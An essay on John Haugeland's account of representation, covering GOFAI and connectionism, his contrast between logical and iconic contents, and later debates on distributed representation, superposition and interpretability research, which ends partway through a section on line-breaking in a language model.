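# John Haugeland on Kinds of Representation and "New-Fangled" AI

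## What Haugeland counted as a representation, and the two kinds of AI he compared

John Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher of mind who wrote on artificial intelligence, on Heidegger, and on how one thing can mean or represent another. He coined the name "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" (GOFAI) for symbolic AI, the view that thinking is the rational manipulation of internal symbols. He used the loose label "new-fangled AI" (NFAI) for every other scientific approach to designing a mind. The most prominent NFAI of the 1990s was the connectionist network, now usually called a neural network, in which simple units pass numerical signals to one another. Symbol systems and networks work differently, and Haugeland asked whether they also represent the world differently and, if so, how.

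Haugeland took a first degree in physics at Harvey Mudd College in 1966 and a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1976. According to the University of Chicago's obituary, *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945-2010*, he worked at Pittsburgh from 1974 and at Chicago from 1999, and left a book on Heidegger two-thirds complete.

Haugeland made his argument about representation in "Representational Genera" ("genera" is the plural of "genus", a broad kind that contains narrower ones). The chapter first appeared in 1991 in *Philosophy and Connectionist Theory*, edited by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and David Rumelhart, and Haugeland reprinted it in 1998 in his collected essays, *Having Thought* (pp. 171–206). Daniel Dennett (1999), in his *Review of Having Thought*, called the chapter a "stunning piece". The philosopher Martin Roth quoted that remark in a blog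 post, *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, but thought the chapter had attracted little attention.

Haugeland compared the two kinds of AI in "What Is Mind Design?", the opening chapter of *Mind Design II* (MIT Press, 1997), an anthology he edited. The first *Mind Design* appeared in 1981. According to Penguin Random House, the second edition kept four essays from the first and added Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" and eleven newer articles, on connectionism, dynamical systems and the debate over symbolic and nonsymbolic models. Carl Craver and Colin Klein reprinted the chapter in *Mind Design III* (2023).

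### GOFAI and the letter game

Haugeland coined the term GOFAI in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, and he explained it again in 2006 to Costas Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. On the GOFAI picture, intelligence consists of a large stock of facts about the world and a flexible ability to reason from them to conclusions and decisions. This rather traditional idea became a research programme because Turing, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and others saw in the early 1950s that arithmetic is only one of the things a computer can do. If a programmer precisely specifies some symbol structures, the operations on them, and the conditions for performing each operation, the machine will carry out the operations, whatever the symbols are. Formal logic already consists in manipulating symbols by explicit rules, and philosophers had associated logic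 with reasoning since Aristotle, so it seemed reasonable to bet that the rest of thinking also worked this way.

A computer handles its symbols by their shape alone, and nothing in the shape of a mark (or in a pattern of voltages) ties it to anything in the world, so we need some other reason to say that the symbols mean something. A chess knight, for example, gets all its significance from the rules of the game, including how it moves, and doesn't refer to anything off the board. Haugeland answered that symbols get their meanings from the pattern they make together, and he illustrated this with a game played with letters.

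The Open University's teaching page *4.1.4 Interpreted automatic formal systems* has a version with fourteen letters, *a* to *n*. A player starts with a string of letters, and a rule determines which letters to add to the end. After *aka* the player must add *ce*, and after *cgmami* the player must add *egj*. Like chess pieces, the letters don't stand for anything outside the game. But suppose each letter stands for a different one of the ten digits and four signs of arithmetic. There are over 87 billion ways to pair them, and here are three.

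| Translation | *aka*, then *ce* | *cgmami*, then *egj* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to *d* are the signs, *e* to *n* the digits 0 to 9 | + 6 +, then × 0 | × 2 8 + 8 4, then 0 2 5 |
| *a* to *j* are the digits 0 to 9, *k* to *n* the signs | 0 + 0, then 24 | 26 × 0 × 8, then 469 |
| *a* = 7, *c* = 1, *e* = 4, *g* = 2, *i* = 5, *j* = 0, *k* = +, *m* = × | 7 + 7, then 14 | 12 × 7 × 5, then 420 |

The first translation yields gibberish, and the second yields well-formed sums with wrong answers. Only the third makes the moves correct arithmetic, which is why we say the letters are about numbers. One string would not be enough to settle the translation, since *aka* followed by *ce* could just as well be 5 + 5 = 10. But each new string rules out more rival translations, and one that keeps producing truths is very unlikely to do so by luck.

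Haugeland called this procedure semantic interpretation, which means assigning meanings to symbols so that they consistently make sense. Truth is the right standard for sums, but questions and orders are neither true nor false, so the general standard has to be the looser one of making sense. The rules of the letter game mention only letters, which is the important point for GOFAI. A machine could follow them with no notion of number and still get its sums right, provided its designer chose rules that never lead from truth to falsehood. A pocket calculator is such a machine. GOFAI is the much bolder hypothesis that a mind is also such a machine, with symbols for boxes, pens and people instead of numbers.

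GOFAI had great trouble with sentences like "The box was in the pen," an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel put forward in 1960 and that Haugeland liked. A translator has to know whether the pen is for writing or for keeping a child in. Storing the sizes of boxes and of both sorts of pen is much easier than getting a symbol system to pick out size as the relevant fact. The number of combinations of facts it might consult grows explosively, and a previous sentence about missing microfilm could make the writing pen the right reading after all. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the results of a generation's work on this problem "were never better than dismal". By the time he named GOFAI, many younger researchers were already moving to connectionism.

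### How a connectionist network works

A unit in a connectionist network does very little. At any moment it has an activation, a number that gives its current state, and it sends this number along its connections to other units. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the signal on the way. The receiving unit adds up what arrives and sets its own activation according to the total:

aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

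Here aᵢ is the activation of a sending unit *i*, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *i* to the receiving unit *j*, and f is a fixed function that converts the total into an activation. A common choice is the S-shaped curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a unit receives activations of 1, 0.5 and 1 from three other units, through weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, which the curve turns into an activation of about 0.71. The second input lowers the total because its weight is negative. If the incoming activations were 0.75, 0 and 1 instead, the total would again be 0.9 and the activation about 0.71. The unit responds only to the sum, so its activation doesn't show how much each input contributed. This is very different from a processor that reads one symbol, looks up a rule and writes another.

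A network's activations change with each new input, but its weights stay the same and determine how it responds to any input, so they serve as its long-term memory. A GOFAI system stores its knowledge as symbolic sentences, and a separate processor has to find the relevant ones. A network doesn't need this search, because signals can only cross it through the weights. The weights can also store a lot, since a thousand units, each connected to every other, have nearly a million of them.

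Nobody could set a million weights by hand, so researchers train the network on examples. They present an input, compare the output with the one they wanted, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the unit above should have responded with 1, its error is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A simple rule is to multiply the error by the activation that came in on each connection and by a small constant that controls the step size, then add the result to that connection's weight. With a constant of 0.5, the weights become roughly 0.94, −0.33 and 0.44. The same input now gives a total of about 1.2 and a response of 0.77, which is slightly closer to 1. (When other units lie between input and output, back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.) A change that helps with one example may worsen the response to another, since both depend on the same weights,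 so training proceeds in small steps through many examples until one set of weights works fairly well on all of them.

### The test for representation

GOFAI researchers and connectionists both said that their systems contained internal representations. In GOFAI these were strings of symbols that a central processor could read, copy and move, while in connectionist systems they were patterns of numbers across many units. Neither description explains what it takes for an inner state to represent anything.

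Some familiar accounts of representation count far too many things as representations, as the philosopher Chauncey Maher shows in a blog post, *Representing plants* (2017). On one account, an effect represents its cause, as smoke represents fire. But every speck of dust has a cause, which it does not represent. On another account, a thing represents whatever it has the job of responding to. This fits a doorbell and allows for error, since a bell that rings because of a short circuit wrongly indicates a visitor. But the valve in a sink has the job of opening when someone turns the knob, and an open valve does not represent a turned knob.

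Haugeland's own test, from page 62 of the 1991 chapter, has three parts. Andy Clark restates it in his book *Being There* (1997), in a passage that Corry Shores (2013), in *Andy Clark. 8.2 of Being There, "What is this Thing Called Representation?"*, summarises:

1. The system has to fit its behaviour to features of its surroundings that it cannot rely on being present.
2. When such a feature is missing, something else stands in for it and guides the behaviour instead.
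3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, which lets the standing-in happen systematically and provides for many related representations.

Haugeland used the example of a plant that follows the sun with its leaves before Clark did. Sunlight makes the leaves turn, and as the sun moves, its light turns them further. The sun itself guides the leaves at every stage, so the plant doesn't need an inner substitute for the sun's position and fails the first condition. Shores contrasts the plant with a solar panel that runs on a program of astronomical predictions. The panel doesn't need to detect the sun, because coordinates guide it instead. Those coordinates come from a system of geometry that could specify any other position equally well, so the panel meets all three conditions.

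The third condition excludes a trickier case, the gastric juices that begin to flow before a meal arrives. On Haugeland's test they represent nothing, even though in a sense they stand in for food that is not there yet. They don't belong to a scheme in which other juices would stand in for other possible meals.

A reader of Maher's post raised a harder example: some plants turn their leaves during the night to face the place where the sun will rise. The sun is absent then, so something inside the plant must guide the leaves, and the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón has described the behaviour in representational terms. Maher replied that complex feedback loops between leaves and environment explain it well enough, and that little would be gained by supposing that anything in the leaf represents where the sun will be. He also doubted that Haugeland thought merely standing in for something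 was enough to make a state a representation. The third condition supports him. The plant is in much the same position as the stomach until someone finds in the leaf a range of states that could have specified other sunrise positions in the same systematic way.

Clark thought the test too strict. His counterexample is a population of neurons in the rat's brain that encodes the direction of the animal's head. The code is systematic, with different states for different directions, but the neurons receive a continuous stream of signals from the rat's body, and Clark wondered whether they could work without it. If they could not, they would fail the first condition, although calling them representations helps to explain what they do. The force of the objection depends on this empirical question, which Clark did not settle. In place of Haugeland's test, he proposed to speak of representation wherever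 a whole system of inner states has the function of carrying specific types of information about the body or the world. The tides vary with the moon but do not represent it, because carrying information about the moon is not their function. For Clark, representation comes in degrees, and a creature that can think about what is wholly absent is the clearest case. So he relaxed Haugeland's demand for absence but kept his demand for a system of related states.

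Usage in computer science is now much looser than either. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a complaint from William Ramsey, who co-edited the volume where Haugeland's chapter first appeared. People in machine learning will call almost any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output a representation, and Ramsey feared that the representational theory of mind was turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". In that sense, the 0.71 in the calculation above would be a representation simply because of where it occurs. The notion of standing in has survived, though. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, still starts from an internal state that has content or stands in for something, such as a part of the environment.

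The 1991 chapter then examines the general scheme of the third condition. English is such a scheme, and so are the conventions for drawing city maps. Schemes fall into families. Natural languages, logical notations and programming languages differ in many ways but are all language-like, and Haugeland called this genus logical. Pictures, maps, scale models and some graphs belong to an image-like genus, which he called iconic. The patterns in a connectionist network do not look much like sentences or pictures, and he wanted to know whether they make up a third genus. Appearance cannot settle that, because the answer depends on what separates one genus of representation from another. Haugeland came to think that sentences and pictures differ in what they represent, whereas the usual account was that they can represent the same thing and differ only in how they do it.

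## Why he thought sentences and pictures have different contents

On the usual account, which Haugeland called "canonical", the sentence "A black dog is asleep on the mat" and a picture of the sleeping dog can have the same content. The picture might convey it by resemblance and the sentence by conventions about words. If they can share a content, it should be possible to translate words into a picture, or a picture into words, without changing the content. As Martin Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, Haugeland attacked this consequence by arguing against several "outlandish theses" about how easy such translation would be. Roth thought this was perhaps the most powerful part of the case against the canonical account.

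### A photograph of a description

Haugeland distinguished representing from recording. Suppose someone types out a description of the dog and photographs the page. The photograph records the description, because it preserves the words well enough for a reader to recover them and their content. But Haugeland thought the content of the photograph itself was only how the page looked, so the photographer had not translated the description into a picture.

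The description and the photograph of the page differ in what would make them wrong. If the dog is in fact white, the description is false, but the photograph is still accurate. If the camera smears the ink, the photograph becomes inaccurate without making the description false.

A real translation would have to produce a picture of the dog from the words, or a description of the dog from a picture. Haugeland observed that this takes "wits", by which he meant background familiarity with the world. A camera can record a page without wits, but someone describing a photograph of a crime scene has to know, for instance, that a certain pattern of light normally comes only from a knife. Haugeland's explanation was that the photograph represents how light varies with the angle of view, not which objects are present or what properties they have. A system without wits can't convert the picture into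 words because the picture lacks the content of the words, which the person describing it has to supply.

The need for wits doesn't by itself prove that sentences and pictures have different contents. Translating Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" into French also takes background knowledge, even though English and French belong to the same genus. There, the knowledge helps a translator choose between two possible contents of the English sentence, and French can express either. Haugeland's claim about pictures was much stronger, so he needed an account of what pictures contain.

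### The Earth and its silhouette

Haugeland thought that logical contents consist of absolute elements, such as a particular object and a specific property. Each element can be identified separately and can recur in other contents. For example, "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is wet" are about the same planet. He thought that iconic contents consist of relative elements, which are values that matter for how they vary from one position to another.

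Haugeland compared the sentence "The Earth is round" with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. Here is a crude silhouette, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 9:

```
9 9 9 9 9 9 9
9 9 1 1 1 9 9
9 1 1 1 1 1 9
9 1 1 1 1 1 9
9 1 1 1 1 1 9
9 9 1 1 1 9 9
9 9 9 9 9 9 9
```

The sentence identifies one object and one property, and the grid identifies neither. The first 1 in the second row represents the brightness in one direction from some viewpoint, not a part of the Earth, and together with the 9 beside it marks an edge. The dark patch could be a planet, a coin or a hole in a bright wall, and the 49 numbers don't determine which. The grid doesn't even show that the object is round, since a ball and a cone seen end on would produce the same numbers.

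The sentence does not specify the brightness. Haugeland pointed out that the sentence would still be true if the Earth were transparent, or exactly as bright as whatever lay behind it, but the silhouette would be wrong.

| Situation | "The Earth is round" | The silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| A dark, spherical Earth against a bright background | True | Accurate |
| A transparent, spherical Earth | True | Inaccurate |
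| A dark, cone-shaped Earth, seen end on | False | Accurate |

So neither content includes the other. But the same is true of "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is wet", which plainly have the same kind of content. The table shows only that the silhouette and the sentence have different contents. The further claim that their contents differ in kind depends on the distinction between absolute and relative elements.

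One objection is that people do see the Earth in such a picture. Haugeland allowed for this by distinguishing a representation's skeletal content, which is what it strictly represents, from what its user's background knowledge adds. The silhouette's skeletal content is just the overall pattern of light and dark from some perspective, and viewers use their background knowledge to see it as the Earth.

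Not everyone would agree with Haugeland about how much of a picture's apparent content the viewer fills in. *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, which lists Haugeland among those who give pictures a special kind of content, starts from what a picture depicts. Dürer's *Praying Hands* depicts two hands and symbolises prayer. For Haugeland, even the hands would be something the viewer fills in. If the drawing strictly represents hands, it represents objects, as sentences do, and his contrast between sentences and pictures becomes much weaker.

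The same paper discusses a case that seems to favour him, but the case doesn't show that a pattern of light is all a picture strictly represents. A picture of Churchill may look exactly like a picture of a wax model of Churchill, so the pattern of light alone doesn't determine which of the two a picture depicts. Background knowledge may be what settles it. But the shapes of the letters in "Churchill" don't determine whom the name refers to either, and nobody concludes from this that the man is no part of what the name represents.

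### Is it only a difference in presentation?

Part of the difficulty is that Haugeland used the word "content" in a way that was not entirely standard, as he admitted in a footnote added in 1997. Most philosophers, and Haugeland himself in his other essays, distinguish a representation's content from the object it represents. The content determines the object, as the sense of "the morning star" determines that the phrase refers to Venus. In the 1991 chapter, he used "content" to mean the object itself, but as the representation presents it, whether or not it really is that way. A content in this sense is a possible object, and there may be no actual object like it.

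Roth quoted the footnote in answer to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who had suggested that Haugeland's thesis depends on what "content" means. If it means the thing referred to, Piccinini argued, the canonical account survives in a modest form, because a sentence and a picture can represent the same objects and properties in different ways. If it means the way a representation presents its object (its mode of presentation), then Haugeland's thesis makes sense, and the modes of sentences and pictures may well be untranslatable. But the thesis is then much less surprising, since hardly anyone thinks that pictures and sentences present things in the same way.

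The footnote rules out the mode-of-presentation reading, but the words "as it is represented to be" let some of it back in. The sentence and the silhouette concern the same planet, and Haugeland can say that they have different objects only because he doesn't count the planet as the object of the silhouette. His answer to Piccinini is therefore only as good as his notion of skeletal content. (Another commenter, Joshua Stern, rejected the starting point and denied that contents are "worldly" at all.)

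A commenter whom Roth addressed as Dan proposed a continuum of representations instead of two kinds. At one end is a full-size model with every detail. A photograph loses the third dimension, and a drawing may reduce a nose to a dot, which keeps only its place in the face. The London Underground map keeps even fewer relations. In a sentence, the only likeness left may be that subject and predicate correspond to object and property. Dan was inclined to call this a difference of format, as the canonical account does. He thought a picture is hard to translate into a single sentence because it always conveys so much that expressing it would take many.

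Roth replied that photographs, the standard examples of iconic representation, have no subject and predicate. A photograph of his cat Sketchy does not state that Sketchy is a cat, and adding more sentences only adds content of a different kind from the photograph's. This reply covers photographs but not representations in the middle of the continuum, such as the Underground map. The map's dots stand for particular stations, which are absolute elements, and its lines show how the stations connect. Haugeland classed maps as iconic, so he needed a reason to give the arrangement more weight than the dots.

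Roth himself also raised the awkward possibility that a sentence could contain the entire content of a picture. If we name the pattern in the silhouette "Gloom", and the content of a name is simply what it refers to, then "The camera caught Gloom" does this. Dan called this a foolproof translation that felt like cheating, and Roth agreed that it was. It looks fair only to someone who thinks that referring to a thing is the same as representing it. Someone could learn to use the name without any idea where the dark part is.

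A list of 49 sentences, each giving the brightness of one cell in the grid, is harder to dismiss. The first might be "The brightness in row 1, column 1 is 9". A simple program could write this list from the grid and redraw the grid from the list without needing any wits or losing any information. Dan came close to this objection when he asked whether a photograph at least says that a pattern of light occurred at a certain position relative to the camera. Roth answered that a photograph represents the pattern without saying *that* it occurred, and that sentences can be true of a photograph's content without representing that content. By this reasoning, the list would only describe or record the picture.

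The reply is consistent, but it weakens Haugeland's evidence for a difference in content, which was that nobody can convert a picture into words without wits. If every conversion that needs no wits counts as mere recording, no conversion could have counted against him. His defender can still point out that the list names positions one at a time and ascribes a property to each, and that nothing in the picture does this, though a defender of the canonical account will call that a difference in format rather than content.

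### Dials, diagrams and maps

In *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, Greenberg (2022) gives an example in which the contents are exactly the same. Two people use a dial with five settings to report how much water is in a tank. They could agree on a uniform rule, one gallon for every 45 degrees, or roll a die to pair angles with volumes at random.

| Angle of the dial | Uniform system | Arbitrary system |
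|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 gallons | 4 gallons |
| 45° | 1 gallon | 2 gallons |
| 90° | 2 gallons | 0 gallons |
| 135° | 3 gallons | 3 gallons |
| 180° | 4 gallons | 1 gallon |

Someone who knows the first two entries of the uniform system can work out the third, but each entry in the arbitrary system has to be learned separately, like the words of a language. Greenberg classifies the uniform system as iconic and the arbitrary one as symbolic. Since they use the same signs for the same contents, the difference must lie in the semantic rules that connect signs with contents. An iconic rule computes the content from the form of the sign, here by dividing the angle by 45, while a symbolic rule is a list of signs paired with contents.

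Haugeland could reply that a single reading on a dial is too simple a test, because it gives only one value. His relative elements need values that vary over positions, as on a chart of the water level during a day. That reply won't help with Euler diagrams, which show how classes are related by drawing circles inside, outside or across one another. Greenberg points out that these diagrams are provably equivalent in expressive power to sentences of a restricted formal language, yet far more iconic than any such sentence. Haugeland would have to class the diagrams as logical, which is hard to believe when they show relations between classes by the arrangement of circles, or stop using content to distinguish the kinds of representation.

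Greenberg's account also handles mixed cases well, because it applies separately to the parts of a representation and to their arrangement. On a seating chart, the names are symbolic and the layout is iconic. We can treat the Underground map the same way, without deciding which feature prevails. For Greenberg, the content of an ordinary picture is a space seen from a viewpoint, which ordinary sentences don't specify. So he can agree with Haugeland that the silhouette and "The Earth is round" differ in content, but still deny that this difference makes one iconic and the other symbolic.

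Richard Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* gives Haugeland more support. Heck examines the mental maps that people use to find their way around. If such a map had the same kind of content as a belief, its content would presumably be a long description of all the spatial relations on the map. But many descriptions, with their clauses in different orders, would do equally well, and nothing in the map favours one of them. Every belief also has a negation, and any two beliefs have a disjunction, but nobody can draw the negation of a map of Boston or a map that means "either this layout or that one". And when a traveller corrects the position of a landmark on the map, its relations to many other landmarks change at once. Heck concludes that the content of a map is a "spatial distribution", roughly a geometrical object. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, also argue that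 cognitive maps differ from beliefs in this respect.

*Pictures Have Propositional Content* rejects the argument from negation. It argues that a limit on what pictures can express does not show that they express something other than propositions, the contents of beliefs and assertions. This seems right, since a language without a word for "not" would have the same limit, and its sentences would still express propositions. The paper also notes that a proposition can be extremely rich in information, so a picture's detail does not rule out propositional content. But Heck's argument about order and revision does not depend on a limit on what pictures can express. Heck argues that the structure of a sentence explains nothing about how people use and correct their maps.

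Heck's support also complicates Haugeland's account. For Heck, the kind of content a mental state has ultimately depends on the kind of representation it involves, and Toribio defends this step from structure to content in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*. Haugeland instead used content to distinguish the kinds of representation. If content depends on structure, structure already distinguishes maps from sentences, and their difference in content follows from it.

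### Models that read pages and caption pictures

Current models that turn images into text on a large scale illustrate Haugeland's two claims, about recording and about wits, though this connection is an inference, since the engineers who built and tested the models had other aims. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) wanted to shorten a language model's input by storing text as an image. Their system compresses a picture of a page into a small number of tokens, the units of data that a model handles, from which a language model reproduces the text. Its precision was about 97% when the text would have taken up to ten times as many tokens as the image, and about 60% at twenty times.

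A picture of a page is an example of Haugeland's photographed description. A reader should be able to recover the words by knowing the alphabet and very little about the world, because letters are just as visible when they make no sense. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with pages of random letters. They compared DeepSeek-OCR, at several levels of compression, with other systems that read text, including PaddleOCR-v5, which keeps letter recognition separate from knowledge of the language.

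| Reader | Precision on ordinary text | Precision on random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, 64 image tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 100 image tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 256 image tokens | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

PaddleOCR-v5 lost only five points, so the letters were legible. Liang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-OCR gets much of its accuracy from guessing what the text is likely to be. It read "Squeaker" as "Square" and the misspelling "ayreadl" as "already". Some of the drop may instead have occurred because 64 tokens couldn't hold a page of random letters, which contains more information than a page of prose because the letters are unpredictable.

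In Haugeland's terms, DeepSeek-OCR uses wits to play back a recording. It uses its knowledge of English to fill in letters that the compression has blurred, but those letters were in the original picture, whereas the person at the crime scene supplies objects and properties that were never in the picture. Wits can also spoil a recording, since a reader who knows English well may report the word that should have been on the page rather than the one that was.

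Captioning is closer to what Haugeland meant by translation. DeepSeek-OCR can also describe photographs in documents, which Wei and colleagues prepared it to do. About a fifth of its training data was general visual material, including captions, and they built its image encoder partly from CLIP, an earlier model trained on images paired with text. So the system is hardly witless. It has learned which words usually go with which patterns of light, much as Haugeland said a person must, so its captions are not a counterexample to his claim. They don't confirm it either, because a defender could say that any system that captions successfully has wits. A counterexample would be a system that described photographs correctly even though nothing in its design or training had connected scenes with words.

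## Whether distributed representation is a third kind

If sentences and pictures differ in what they represent, as Haugeland argued, then a third genus would need a third sort of content, not just an unusual way of storing things. Neural networks' representations would qualify only if their contents were made of elements that are neither absolute, like the Earth and its roundness, nor relative, like the values in the silhouette.

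Networks store things in an unusual way. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, started from the simplest arrangement, a "local" representation, in which each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, an item is a pattern across many units, and each unit also contributes to the patterns for other items, so the same unit might help represent a dog on one occasion and a teapot on another. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), we therefore can't interpret the state of one unit without knowing the states of the others. But much the same is true of spelling. The "d" in "dog" also occurs in "bread" and means nothing by itself in either word, and nobody thinks this makes written English a separate genus of representation.

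### Skills as contents

The philosopher Jacob Browning, in *Making Common Sense*, reports without quoting him that Haugeland suggested thinking of distributed representations as representing skills, or know-how. The suggestion seems to have been tentative. Browning says that Haugeland opened up an approach to common sense based on such representations but did not take it himself. Martin Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* says only that Haugeland wanted to "consider" whether distributed representation is a genus. Tim van Gelder's encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* also treats Haugeland's idea as a suggestion, citing it as an example of how the essence of distributed representation might lie in something other than how items correspond to units.

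Browning's own example is a network that drives on a highway and has to keep the car midway between the lane markers and at a constant distance from the car in front. Training tunes it to lane markers, car shapes and distances, and it can ignore the cars' colour. Its few outputs include slowing down and turning left. For Browning, the skeletal content of the network's representation (what it strictly represents) is just the association between certain visual patterns and the output each should trigger. Nothing in the network looks like a car or describes the road.

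This would give distributed contents a structure of their own. The sentence "The car in front is close" identifies an object and a property, but neither it nor a photograph of the car specifies how to respond. The network's association includes the response, but it need not identify the car as an object or preserve the pattern of light. So we could repeat the argument about the Earth and its silhouette, and conclude that none of the three contents includes another.

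Having a skill is not obviously the same as representing one. The valve in a sink also links an input to an output, and it represents nothing. Haugeland's own test requires something to stand in for a feature that may be absent, but the lane markers are in view the whole time the network follows a bend. The network comes closer to meeting the last part of the test, because other weights would give it other skills in a systematic way, but that doesn't establish what any of those skills stands in for.

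It is also hard to say what would make such a representation wrong. Browning considers a deer on the highway, which is so rare that the network probably has no representation of it. The network will treat the deer as a generic obstacle and, with luck, brake. If it accelerates instead, we could say either that it has misrepresented the situation or that it has accurately represented a bad way of driving. If the content is just the network's skill, the second answer seems unavoidable, and the representation can never be wrong.

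One possible solution is to compare skills with orders, which are neither true nor false but can still be good or bad. "Brake if the car in front is too close" is a sensible order, whatever the driver does. But that order is a sentence, and a long enough book of such sentences might cover everything the network does. Haugeland could answer that the book would only describe the skill, but this answer is no stronger here than it was for the picture and the list of brightness values.

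### Two associations in four weights

Van Gelder's paper "What Is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" appeared in the volume that first published Haugeland's chapter. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is another name for connectionism.) The paper defines distributed representation by superposition, where the same resources represent several items at once. Van Gelder had already argued in his 1989 dissertation, *Distributed Representation*, that distributed representations form a "natural genus" with superposition as its essence. He therefore had a firmer answer than Haugeland to whether distributed representation is a third kind, but on different grounds.

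A network with two input units and two output units is enough to show superposition. Its four weights form a matrix:

```
2    1
3   −2
```

Each row of the matrix gives the weights into one output unit, and the unit's output is the weighted sum of the cue values, with no nonlinear function applied. The cue (1, 1) produces 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is (3, 1). The cue (1, −1) produces 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 + 2 = 5, so the output is (1, 5). The network stores both associations in the same four weights. To build the matrix, we multiply each output value by each cue value, halve the result, and add the contributions from the two associations.

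| Weight | From (1, 1) → (3, 1) | From (1, −1) → (1, 5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Top right | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

The associations don't interfere because the cues are at right angles. When the first cue arrives, the second association adds 0.5 − 0.5 to one total and 2.5 − 2.5 to the other, both zero. However, damaging a single weight can affect both associations. If we set the top left weight to 0, the outputs become (1, 1) and (−1, 5), and the first value of each is wrong.

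Van Gelder claimed that superposition covers "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution", in optics and the brain as well as in connectionism (quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*). That seems a fair claim for a definition of distribution, but it doesn't give Haugeland a third genus, because superposition is a property of a representation's vehicle. The vehicle is the physical state that has causal powers and produces behaviour, while the content is what the representation means (Egan 2014).

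The four weights do not determine what they represent. The cues could be codes for two countries and the outputs codes for their capitals, which would make the contents logical. Or each output could give the brightness of two neighbouring points in a picture, which would make the contents iconic. Storing either pair of associations in two separate matrices would remove the superposition without changing the contents. Similarly, a double exposure holds two scenes on the same piece of film but is still a photograph.

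Van Gelder could reply that Haugeland was wrong to classify representations by content. Greenberg and Heck gave reasons to classify them by their rules or structure instead, and superposition is at least a difference of structure. But Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representation as one way to implement, in a parallel machine, schemes such as semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled links between concepts. They did not see it as an alternative to such schemes. If they were right, a representation can be both logical and distributed, so even a difference of structure may not make distributed representation a third kind.

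### More features than dimensions

Superposition is one of the main topics for researchers who study the internal workings of present-day neural networks. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of possible activations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has distinguished two ideas that the term "distributed representation" may conflate. One is composition, which represents a thing by combining features, as patterns for "red" and "square" might together represent a red square. The other is superposition, in which the directions overlap because the network has more features than dimensions. A representation can use both, but Anthropic found them fundamentally in tension.

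Composition does not distinguish networks from symbolic systems. LibreTexts makes this point about concepts made up of features, since symbolic systems can also describe a dog and a cat by lists that share the entry "furry". Overlap between directions is more distinctive of networks.

The best-known demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only two features when many of them tended to occur together. When each feature was rare, it kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

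A little trigonometry shows why rarity matters. To check for a feature, the network measures how far the activation extends in that feature's direction. A feature at full strength gives 1 in its own direction, 0.31 in the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 in the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with 0 removes the interference:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
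|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 are present, but the readings miss both and indicate feature 2, which is absent. Such mistakes do little harm in a network if that combination hardly ever occurs.

Large models have thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to each other. Liu, Liu and Gore argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this geometry helps explain why larger models perform better. The average squared overlap between random directions in *m* dimensions is 1/*m*, so doubling the dimensions halves it. They found that open language models superpose their features heavily and that the models' error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as their width grows.

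This work supports van Gelder's view that superposition is central to how networks represent things. It does not answer Haugeland's question, because the corners of the pentagon could stand for five people or five levels of brightness.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some individual features look like names. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reports a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in various languages and in a photograph. This direction picks out one object and can combine with many other features, so it is close to what Haugeland meant by an absolute element.

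A better candidate for an image comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Suppose the limit is 60 characters and the line so far has 54. After a space, "cat" will fit but "elephant" won't. The model receives its text as tokens of varying length, so it has to compute how many characters the line contains.

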